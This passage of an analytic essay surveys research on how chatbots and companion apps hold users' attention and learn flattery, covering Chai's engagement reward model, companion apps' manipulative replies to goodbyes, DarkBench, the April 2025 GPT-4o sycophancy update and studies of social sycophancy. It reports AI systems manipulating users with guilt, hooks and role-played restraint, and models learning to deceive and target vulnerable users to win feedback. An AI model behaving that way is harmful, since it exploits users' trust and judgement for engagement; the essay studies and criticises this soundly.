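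Marcuse's recent followers mostly have other concerns. Simpson and Sima argue that the internet awakens a desire for closeness and then frustrates it. They cite the suicide of a young man who had become attached to an AI companion, and surveys in which two-thirds to three-quarters of young Americans say they feel lonely. The surveys don't show whether the internet made people lonely or lonely people went online, and a single death cannot establish a general pattern. Güzeldere argues that AI perpetuates domination by exploiting data, nature and labour. That may well be so, but an AI system could exploit all three and still give its users accurate answers that they sensibly check.

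Celis Bueno and Markelj (2024), in *Towards a Posthumanist Critique of Large Language Models*, object to how these critics understand the user they want to protect. They take issue with the linguist Emily Bender, who holds that language models rearrange text without any access to meaning and that readers wrongly imagine a mind behind the words. They compare her complaint to Plato's complaint about writing, which seems to speak intelligently but gives the same reply to every question. In their view, such critics assume an independent human subject who picks up technology and puts it down again. Stiegler denied that such a person exists, because he thought humans became human through their tools.

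If that is correct, there is no unaided mind to return to, and anyone who says that AI erodes thinking must say what they are comparing it with. A student who drafts essays with a chatbot has to be compared with one who uses books and a word processor, and both rely on writing, which Plato distrusted. Critics can still argue that people lose skills by using AI, but they are then comparing two sets of tools, and a skill may be worth giving up, as few people regret being unable to recite Homer from memory.

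### Four predictions

None of these authors proposed a hypothesis to test experimentally, and it is disputable whether their theories could be refuted as wholes. But the theories do imply some claims about AI users that could turn out to be false.

1. Commercial systems hold people's attention against their considered wishes. This comes from Adorno and Horkheimer, Stiegler and Zuboff. If it is true, people will often stay longer than they meant to and regret it afterwards, and the gap should be wider where a company earns more from longer use. Marcuse would add that the considered wishes are suspect as well, which makes his version of the claim much harder to check.

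2. The look of reason wins assent without regard to truth. Horkheimer feared this when he wrote of thoughts that people accept without thinking them through. Orderly steps, technical terms or a display of reasoning should then raise the acceptance of wrong answers about as much as that of right ones. The false acceptance rate would go up, and discrimination would not improve.

3. Use erodes the skill it replaces. This is Stiegler's proletarianisation. People who have relied on a system for some time should do worse without it than they did before, and worse than similar people who never used it. It is not enough to find that they do better with the system than without it. A cyclist is slower on foot, and that doesn't mean that the bicycle has weakened her legs.

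4. Use narrows the range of thought. Adorno and Horkheimer expected sameness from any culture made to a formula, and Nony and Alombert expect it from AI. The simplest version is that people who use the same model will produce work that is more alike, which researchers can count. Marcuse meant something that is harder to count. A thousand essays might differ in every sentence and still all take the same things for granted.

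## How chatbots and companion apps hold their users' attention

Older theories imply that commercial systems hold people's attention against their considered wishes. A chatbot could do this even if nobody intended it to. The simplest way is for a company to reward its software for longer conversations without looking too closely at how the software gets them.

Suppose the traveller asks whether her power bank can go in her suitcase. The system could say no and tell her to carry it in the cabin, or it could say that a rule about this catches many people out and ask if she would like to hear it. From past conversations, it can predict how many more turns (a message and its answer) each reply will lead to. The last column shows how much she would value the exchange on reflection, on an arbitrary scale. The system never receives these scores.

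| Reply | Further turns | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Settles the question | 2 | 10 |
| Withholds a detail | 5 | 8 |

A system that maximises turns picks the second reply, which adds three turns to the conversation but gives her two points less value. Nobody instructed it to withhold anything from her, and it needs no concept of withholding, because it has learned only which replies people tend to answer.

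The company could add the user's satisfaction to the score. If the score is turns plus *w* times value, the two replies score 2 + 10*w* and 5 + 8*w*, so the more useful one scores higher only if *w* is above 1.5. With a smaller weight, the company can truthfully say that it optimises for satisfaction, even though the reply with the hook still scores higher.

Counting turns makes some sense, because longer conversations are often better. A third reply might answer at once and add that her airline also weighs hand luggage, starting a useful five-turn exchange worth 12 points to her. But counting turns gives this reply exactly the same score as the withholding one.

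### Chai's experiment with rewarding engagement

The company behind Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters, published an account of this kind of optimisation a few months after ChatGPT appeared. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe three steps:

1. They took GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters, and trained it further on novels and other literature. Ordinary dialogue had made it bland.
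2. They trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict from a conversation whether a reply would keep the user talking. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent anything at all afterwards. Other versions used star ratings, or counted a reply as a failure if the user pressed the button for a new one.
3. At each turn the chatbot drafted several replies, four in the first tests, and the app showed the user whichever one the reward model scored highest.

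The company then compared users who had this system with users who had the same chatbot without it. Those with the system sent up to 70% more messages per session. In tests on groups of at least 10,000 new users, retention rose by more than 30%. This is a relative increase, so if 10 in 100 new users would otherwise have come back on a given day, a 30% rise means that 13 did. Each tenfold increase in the reward model's training examples added roughly 11 percentage points to the gain in messages per session.

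This works without anyone at Chai writing a manipulative line. Suppose that one draft in ten happens to end on a hook, and that the reward model always scores those drafts highest. If the chatbot writes only one draft, the user sees a hook 10% of the time. If the reward model selects from four drafts, the user sees a hook whenever at least one of them has one, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Selection more than triples the number of hooks the user sees, even though the chatbot writing the drafts is unchanged.

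Irvine and colleagues assume that people who talk for longer are enjoying themselves. That may be true of many Chai users, but the length of a conversation doesn't show whether someone enjoyed it. The experiment is also old and used GPT-J, which is tiny by current standards, though the method would work with any model.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Usage logs normally can't show whether people stay because they want to or because they have trouble leaving. A goodbye is an exception, because the user has just said she wants to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied goodbyes for this reason in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*.

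They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. A search for 60 farewell phrases found at least one in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two more recent datasets. People said goodbye more often in longer conversations, and did so in more than half of very long ones.

The researchers next audited six popular companion apps, using GPT-4o to play the user. In each conversation, it chatted for four exchanges and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies to these farewells from each app, 1,200 in all, and two coders coded them for six manipulative tactics. PolyBuzz replied manipulatively to 59% of farewells, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.ai to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes mental wellness and belongs to a public benefit corporation,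 never did.

The paper's main figure of 37.4% is based on 374 manipulative replies out of 1,000 from five apps, excluding Flourish. Including Flourish would lower it to 31%. The abstract gives an older figure of 43%, which the detailed results don't support.

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion they had built on GPT-4. Participants then sent a goodbye message and received one of six replies at random. One reply was neutral, and the other five each used a different tactic from the audit. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

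| Tactic | What the chatbot's reply did | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average messages after the goodbye | Average seconds after the goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of missing out | Said it had one more thing to say | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Coercive restraint | Acted out grabbing the user's arm | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 |
| Pressure to respond | Complained of not getting an answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 |
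| Premature exit | Asked if the user was leaving already | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Emotional neglect | Said it existed only for the user | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Not in the experiment | 3.2% | – | – |
| None (neutral farewell) | Wished the user a peaceful day | – | 0.23 | 16 |

The audit shares add up to more than 100% because one reply could use several tactics.

#### Fourteen times almost nothing

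The often-repeated finding that manipulative farewells raise engagement "by up to 14×" comes from the top and bottom rows of this table. People who got the neutral farewell sent 0.23 messages on average, while those who got the fear-of-missing-out hook sent 3.60. That increase of only 3.37 messages is more than 14 times the baseline because almost everyone who got the neutral farewell left at once. The hook added 82 seconds to a 15-minute conversation, making it about 9% longer.

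A manipulative reply held people for about 40 extra seconds on average, weighting each tactic by how common it was in the audit. If 12% of conversations include a goodbye and 37% of goodbyes get such a reply, then by a rough calculation the average conversation grows by about two seconds. Even if half of all conversations included a goodbye, the increase would be less than ten seconds. The effect may be larger in real apps, which can repeat these tactics and whose users may care about their companion in a way that paid participants don't. But farewell messages alone cannot explain why some people spend hours a day on these apps. If the same kinds of reply appear throughout the conversation, they may have a much larger effect there, where no goodbye marks the point at which the user wanted to stop.

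Another weakness of the experiment as evidence of capture is that the participants had not decided to leave. The researchers told them when to say goodbye and gave them three messages to choose from. A participant who was happy to keep talking to the companion was not acting against her own wishes by doing so.

#### Curiosity and anger

De Freitas and colleagues also asked participants how they had felt when the reply came, and tested which feelings statistically accounted for the extra engagement. Curiosity accounted for the effect of the fear-of-missing-out hook on time, messages and words. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages and words under every tactic, but not for extra time, which is consistent with people sending an angry reply and then leaving. Guilt and enjoyment did not account for any of the extra engagement. Participants gave these ratings after the chat, so those who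 stayed after a fear-of-missing-out hook may have inferred from staying that they were curious.

A usage log records messages sent after the manipulative reply as engagement, even when the user is still trying to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had sent at least one such message. In three-quarters of them the participant restated the intention to leave. About 43% answered politely, and some reassured the chatbot or offered to come back later. One told the chatbot that claimed to exist only for its user, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

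A second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested whether the hook depends on a relationship with the chatbot. It didn't seem to, since the effect was the same after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. But both are very short compared with months with a companion, so the result provides little evidence about guilt or obligation, which may take longer to build.

#### The cost to the company

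In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with a fictional app and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using it. The neutral farewell scored 46, coercive restraint 74, emotional neglect 70 and pressure to respond 60. The fear-of-missing-out hook scored 43, no worse than the neutral message. So the tactic that held people longest was also the least likely to make them want to quit, and a company that tracked both engagement and cancellations would learn to keep it.

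People rated the hook as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. But in Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas says that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. In a later summary of the research, De Freitas (2026) adds that curiosity has less effect on people who perceive a manipulative intent. This is mild evidence against Adorno and Horkheimer's view that people go on consuming what they see through.

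It also suggests that a warning should tell users that the "one more thing" is a way of keeping them in the chat, which they may not know. Karpas reports that most of the recent US state bills on chatbot safety instead require companies to tell users, at intervals, that they are talking to a machine. Michal Luria, who studies dark patterns at the Center for Democracy and Technology, objects that nearly all users already know this.

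#### Did anyone intend it?

The audit can't show whether the companies designed these replies, and its evidence is mixed. Flourish gave none of them, which De Freitas and colleagues take as a sign that a company's aims shape its chatbot. But Flourish is only one app, and it differs from the others in many ways besides its aims. Chai had the lowest rate of such replies among the other five apps, although it had published its method for maximising engagement two years earlier.

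The mix of tactics is also odd for a system tuned to keep people talking. The most effective tactic made up only 15.5% of the manipulative replies, while the clingy replies that worked worst made up more than half. The models may be imitating the needy lovers and friends of popular fiction. The audit also has no human baseline, and an ordinary friend might say "leaving already?" too.

Text in the interface is easier to trace to a company's decisions than text a chatbot generates in conversation. Neuroscience News quotes the warning that Character.ai showed to people deleting their accounts, which told them they would lose "the love we shared". Because the message was fixed, somebody at the company had to approve it.

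### Dark patterns in general-purpose chatbots

Most people use general assistants, not companion apps. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests these assistants with 660 prompts, each meant to draw out one of six kinds of behaviour. The prompts were written partly by hand and partly by language models. The researchers gave them to 14 models. Three of those models then judged all the replies, and human annotators reviewed samples of the judgements. One judge, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, was more lenient than the other two about how far Gemini models favoured Google.

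| Category | What counts as an instance | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it | 79% |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing dangerous or misleading material on request | 55% |
| Anthropomorphisation | Suggesting that the chatbot is a person or has feelings | 35% |
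| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Reinforcing the user's views, even slightly dishonestly | 13% |

The average across all categories was 48%, with models ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. For user retention alone, the figures ranged from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B.

Most of these numbers have little to do with attention. Harmful generation is a serious fault, but of another kind. Even "user retention" measures friendly talk in a single reply, with no real user involved, and the benchmark doesn't test whether such talk keeps anybody in a conversation. The rates also overstate what people would meet in ordinary use, because the prompts are written to provoke each behaviour. The abstract's claim that some models "are explicitly designed" to favour their makers' products goes beyond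 the evidence, because a test of outputs cannot reveal a design decision.

The 14 models date from 2022 to 2024 and their developers have since replaced them, so the scores can't be used to judge which current product to trust. But the behaviour varied a great deal between developers, which shows that building a chatbot doesn't inevitably produce it.

A benchmark that uses a language model as judge also doesn't measure whether people notice dark patterns. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people eleven scenarios, each with one neutral reply and one that contained a dark pattern, and interviewed them about both. Like Ibrahim and colleagues, they define dark patterns to include those that emerged in training without anyone intending them.

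Participants readily objected when a chatbot claimed authority it didn't have, pried into private matters, pushed a product or agreed with them for no good reason. They often missed politeness, flattery and long-windedness, or took them for normal chatbot behaviour, especially if they were concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgement. Shi and colleagues mention similar findings from research on websites, where aggressive tricks provoked a backlash, while subtle ones often went unnoticed and more than doubled sign-ups to a dubious service.

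Some participants recognised a pattern and liked it anyway, because they found it comforting, convenient or entertaining. These cases wouldn't count as manipulation under a definition that requires secrecy. Whether they count as attention capture would depend on whether these people still approved later. With 34 participants, the study can describe reactions but can't show how common they are. It probably also overstates how well people detect manipulation, because a manipulative reply is much easier to spot with a neutral one beside it.

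### Do long conversations do people harm?

None of this shows that people who talk to chatbots for a long time would prefer not to. One approach is to track what happens to them. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 adults, run by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to one of nine conditions, which combined three forms of chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an expressive, engaging voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or free choice).

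People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start. This result is the one usually quoted, but the researchers did not assign how long people used the chatbot, so people whose month was going badly may have talked to ChatGPT more because of it.

Across all participants, average loneliness fell slightly, and so did time spent with other people. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that either change could have come from the season or the holidays, because the trial had no group without a chatbot.

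The random assignment does support some firmer conclusions. People used the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day, the neutral voice for 5.6 and text for 4.4, so the form of the chatbot did affect how long they stayed. Talking may simply take longer than typing, but that wouldn't explain the gap between the two voices. Among people who spent equal time, users of the engaging voice were *less* dependent on the chatbot than users of text, but this is weak evidence for expressive design because the comparison isn't fair. Six minutes a day is average for a voice user but unusually high for a text user, so holding time constant compares ordinary voice users with unusually keen text users and loses much of the benefit of randomising.

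Participants were asked to use ChatGPT for five minutes a day and averaged 5.32. The typical participant did the task and stopped, and the text group averaged slightly under five minutes. The heaviest user reached 28 minutes. ChatGPT in early 2025 was evidently easy for most of these people to stop using, but they had joined a study rather than sought out a companion, and more than 70% had never used a companion app.

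### People who use chatbots for company

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) surveyed 1,131 US adults who use Character.ai and had sought out an AI companion. Of these, 237 also shared their chats, a total of 4,664 sessions of about 100 messages each.

Only 12% of users gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their favourite chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner". Of those who shared their chats, 93% had at least one companion-like conversation. People often come for entertainment and end up finding companionship, though some may only be acting it out, since many of the conversations were romantic role-play.

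Users who mainly wanted companionship reported lower well-being, by 0.48 points on the study's scale. Single people scored 0.47 points lower than others in the same analysis. More intense use of the app in general went with *higher* well-being. Zhang and colleagues report that the gap between companionship users and others widened with intensity. For most users, well-being was 0.30 points higher for each step up in intensity. The analysis subtracts 0.31 from that for companionship users, so their well-being was about the same at all levels of intensity.

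The questionnaire's measure of "intensity", adapted from a scale used in research on Facebook, covers how proud people are to use the chatbots and how far the app is part of their routine, as well as how often they use it, so it is not a measure of time spent. People who like a product may well also be satisfied with their lives. When the researchers analysed the chats instead of people's own descriptions, the positive link between intensity and well-being disappeared, but the negative link between companionship and well-being remained.

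Stanford's (2026) news story on the research says that opening up to chatbots made some people feel worse, but a survey taken at one moment can't show that. Lonely people may turn to chatbots, and Zhang and colleagues did find that users with fewer close contacts were more likely to want companionship from the app and confided more in it. Both effects could occur at once. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes research that followed adults in four countries for 12 months. It found that loneliness preceded greater use of chatbots for company, and that this use preceded greater loneliness. Following people over time gives better evidence than a single survey, but it still can't rule out a third cause, such as a divorce that increases both loneliness and chatbot use over several months.

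Harm and capture are different. On full reflection, someone may want a chatbot's company even if she knows it leaves her a little lonelier. Another user may stay up an hour later than he wanted every night talking to a chatbot, without becoming any lonelier.

### The dispute over addiction

Many writers describe heavy use as addiction. If they are right, these users by definition keep doing something they have reason to stop, but the evidence for the label comes mostly from people who complain. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* covers an analysis of 334 forum posts and comments. The posters described failed attempts to quit and chatbots that took over their thoughts. The researchers attribute the pull to how easily people can get exactly what they want from a chatbot, in endless supply. They distinguish three patterns: escape into fantasy role-play,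 emotional attachment, and compulsive rounds of question and answer.

Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* reports a similar study of 318 posts by teenagers. The study found all six components that psychologists use to identify behavioural addictions, including withdrawal, conflict and tolerance. Matt Namvarpour, its first author, said many teenagers began with something that felt harmless and later struggled to step away "even when they wanted to".

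Those last words describe attention capture almost exactly, and there is no reason to doubt the teenagers. Forum studies can show that the problem exists and what it is like, but they can't show how common it is, because people who feel fine about their chatbots don't write posts about quitting them. Finding all six components somewhere in 318 posts is also much weaker evidence than finding all six in one person.

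A review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots (Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*). The reviewers accept that people form meaningful connections with these systems, but conclude that the studies do not show either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They instead see a wide spectrum of involvement.

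The disagreement is partly about what "attachment" means. In psychology it means more than fondness, because an attachment figure is someone whose presence makes a person feel safe and whose absence distresses them. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that some users grieve when an update changes their companion's personality. This resembles distress at a separation, but people also grieve when a long-running television series ends, so grief alone doesn't establish attachment in the psychological sense.

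Definitions of addiction are no clearer. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, a review of research on problematic AI use, cites one that combines excessive attachment to AI systems with difficulty stopping their use. Researchers who use this definition can't test whether attachment causes addiction, because the definition already includes attachment.

The review concludes only that proof is lacking, so it should not reassure anyone too much. Attention capture also does not depend on how the dispute ends, because a person without any disorder can regularly stay half an hour longer than she wants.

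### Limits that users set for themselves

Economists can measure unwanted use without diagnosing anyone, by offering people a way to restrict their own future behaviour and recording whether they take it. Someone who expects to use an app for exactly as long as she thinks best has no reason to set a limit. If she sets one that will cut her off, she expects to want more time later than she wants now, and she prefers her present judgement.

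Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song applied this to social media in *Digital Addiction* (2022), an experiment with about 2,000 American adults. They recorded participants' screen time with a phone app, which also let a randomly chosen group set daily limits for each app in advance. Nobody paid this group to use the limits or to cut down. Over 12 weeks, they spent about 22 minutes a day (16%) less than the others on Facebook, Instagram and similar apps. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song fitted a model to the results and estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. The estimate is higher than 16% partly because people underestimate their future self-control problems and so set looser limits than they need.

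They also paid another group to cut down on social media for three weeks. Use fell by nearly an hour a day and stayed lower after the payments stopped, which suggests that using social media now makes people want it more later. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, long-standing users of Character.ai used it more intensely than newcomers, either because the habit grows or because people who never liked it have left. Paying users to take a break could show which explanation is right. If the habit grows, they should use the app less afterwards.

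For chatbots, the most informative trial would vary the design and the limits together. Researchers would give half the participants a chatbot with hooks, such as withheld details or pleas to stay, and half a chatbot without them. Within each half, a random group could set daily limits. Suppose the results were as follows, in minutes a day:

| | No limits available | Limits available | Use that the limits remove |
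|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without hooks | 30 | 28 | 2 |
| Chatbot with hooks | 40 | 30 | 10 |

The hooks add ten minutes of use a day, but only two when people can limit their use, so eight of the ten minutes look like capture. If use with limits had been 38 minutes instead of 30, the hooks would still have added ten minutes, but we would have to conclude that people were happy with nearly all of them.

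The method has weaknesses. People who don't realise they overuse an app set no limits, so the trial would understate the problem for them. Others may set limits because they think they should, and be no happier for it. Users who reach their limit can open a different chatbot on a different device, so the researchers would need to record more than one app. Someone who overrides their limit at midnight might be giving in to a hook or having a conversation they badly need, and researchers could ask them about it the next morning.

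## How training for approval produces flattery, and what flattery does to judgement

Chai rewarded its chatbot for longer conversations. A company can also train a chatbot to be liked, and the large developers all do some version of this. People tend to like those who agree with them, so a model that learns from their approval can learn sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

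### From raters' choices to a reward

In its standard form, preference training has three steps:

1. **Raters compare two answers.** Suppose the traveller had written, "Power banks go in the suitcase, right?" One answer agrees with her. The other tells her to carry it in the cabin. A rater picks the better one.
2. **A reward model learns to predict the choice.** Like Chai's, it gives every answer a score, *r*, but developers adjust it until answers that raters prefer get higher scores.
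3. **The language model trains to score well.** It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each round of training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

A formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model usually links the scores to the choices:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

The probability P that a rater prefers answer *a* to answer *b* depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. If the scores are equal, P is 50%. The gap, *a*'s score minus *b*'s, is ln(P/(1 − P)).

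Suppose that when two answers are otherwise equally good, raters pick the one that agrees with the user 60% of the time. The reward model then learns to score the agreeing answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Raters can show this preference without wanting flattery, for example by giving the user the benefit of the doubt when they are unsure.

How much this matters depends partly on how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to how it wrote before, and the penalty's strength is called β. In theory, if two answers start out equally likely, training changes the odds between them to exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their scores. With β at 1, the model agrees 60% of the time, as often as the raters chose agreement. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the odds to about 58 to 1, so the model agrees 98% of the time.

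Flattery also depends on how well raters can recognise a correct answer. Suppose the rewards for accuracy and agreement are added together. If raters pick the accurate answer over an inaccurate one 80% of the time, accuracy adds ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, to the reward, and the model learns to correct the traveller. If they seldom know the airline's rule and pick the accurate answer only 55% of the time, accuracy adds about 0.20, and the wrong answer that agrees with her outscores the right one. Flattery is therefore probably most common on questions that raters can't check, such as whether someone treated her sister fairly.

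Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who's in Charge?* that developers now train models on synthetic examples generated from written principles as well as on human feedback, which still plays a central part. They add that most preference data records short-term preferences. A rater judges advice when reading it, before anyone has followed it.

### Training on feedback from users

Flattery may work better on users who click thumbs up or thumbs down than on paid raters, because these users are judging answers about themselves, while paid raters mostly judge answers to other people's questions.

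Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned extreme ways of gaming the feedback, including manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. The problem is therefore easy to miss. At that rate, an auditor who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

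This result is now old and comes from older models, and the researchers deliberately made the simulated users vulnerable. It shows that a model can learn selective manipulation from approval alone, but not how often this has happened in a real product.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented real case is milder. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which the company rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

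OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the primary reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. It gave no results for versions of the model with individual changes removed, so the thumbs data is only a plausible cause.

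The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests that OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. The company relied on the good results and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong. A trial that measures whether users like a model is unlikely to catch this fault, because the fault is that the model pleases them too much. In its first statement on the episode, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let behavioural problems block them.

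OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. Some time before the update, The Decoder, a technology news site, had reported that OpenAI wanted its models to act like a "firm sounding board" rather than dole out praise. OpenAI released the April model anyway, because the rule was only one of several influences on its training.

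The Model Spec of October 2026 explains the reasons more fully. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says the document is built around five values, one of which is human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI writes, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need its abilities. The model should consider how users might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think. For example, if a user might later regret an angry email, the model can raise that possibility. But it should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as the user's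 actual decision.

That is close to the standard of reflection in the definition of attention capture, with a safeguard against paternalism. Mowshowitz mainly complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. The email example fits this complaint, since few people would object to one reminder. A user who has heard the reminder and asks for an even angrier draft is a harder case.

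### How often models take the user's side

Factual flattery is easy to catch because someone can look up the airline's rule. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) studies social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting the user. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that she did what was right for her, the reply contradicts her statement but affirms her actions.

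Cheng and colleagues sent three sets of messages to 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. They then used another language model to classify whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or proposed to do.

| Messages | Number | Endorsement by people | Endorsement by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | "48% more" than people |
| Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
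| Statements about harmful or dishonest acts | 6,560 | – | 47% |

The Decoder describes a Reddit post in which someone asked whether it had been wrong to hang rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

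The "48% more" in the first row is ambiguous. Cheng and colleagues' chart shows each model's difference from the human rate of 39%, which suggests an increase of 48 percentage points, to an endorsement rate of about 87%. If the increase is proportional, the rate is only about 58%.

They also count only the replies that explicitly took a side. For a typical model, this left 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements. The 47% endorsement rate for harmful acts is therefore roughly one in ten of all replies to those statements, and most replies neither endorsed nor rejected the act. Leaving those replies out may make models look worse than they are, though helping with a bad plan without comment is hardly resistance. Cheng, Lee and colleagues report in their 2025 preprint, an earlier version of the paper, that their findings hold when they include implicit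 affirmation.

The zero in the second row arises because the researchers chose only posts on which the community's verdict went against the poster, so the models could only match that verdict or be more lenient. Individual commenters also disagree with the majority. The result held up when Cheng and colleagues checked it against the judgements of paid crowdworkers. The models are also dated, and Anthropic writes that sycophancy has declined from one generation of models to the next but has not disappeared.

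### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four Reddit disputes in which the community had blamed the person who posted, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had supposedly done. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a live chatbot, which the researchers had set up either to endorse the participant's side or to disapprove of it. The numbers below are differences on a seven-point scale between people who got the flattering version and people who got the critical one.

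| | First experiment | Second experiment | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Conflict | Imagined | Imagined | Their own |
| How far they felt in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

A point on a seven-point scale is a large effect for one short conversation, and more surprising because the participants had lived through these conflicts and must already have had opinions about them. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants with a critical adviser apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those with a flattering one. The flattering replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider that person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

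People also rated the flattering adviser's answers 9% to 15% higher for quality and were about 13% more willing to come back to it. In the first and third experiments, they scored it 6% to 9% higher on two measures of trust. Many described it as "objective" or "fair". This matters for the reward formula because the model is trained on the clicks of people who would prefer the flattering answer in a comparison.

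In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had, though an AI had written every reply. Those who were told it was an AI trusted the reply less, but its flattery affected them just as much. This is another reason to doubt that the reminders in the US state bills will do much.

The second experiment reused replies from the first with new participants, so it also serves as a replication. The effect on certainty was about a quarter smaller but still large. One team ran all three experiments, and a replication by other researchers, preferably outside the United States, would be more useful than another by the same team.

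A more serious weakness is that nobody received neutral advice. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. But without a neutral group, the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them doubt themselves.

In the live chat, nobody knew who had been in the right. Some participants had probably behaved well, and the critical chatbot disapproved of them too. A participant who decided to apologise for something that wasn't her fault would still count as a good result. The imagined disputes have less of this problem, if any, because the community had given a verdict on them. So the live experiment is good evidence that a flattering or critical adviser changes people's judgement of their own conduct, and the two experiments with imagined disputes are better evidence that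 flattery can change it for the worse. All three measured only what people felt and intended just afterwards, so we don't know whether anyone lost a friend as a result.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues, a team of four including two Anthropic researchers, looked for similar effects in ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. They call a person *disempowered* in a situation if her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript seldom shows any of these, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning signs that a conversation could leave someone disempowered.

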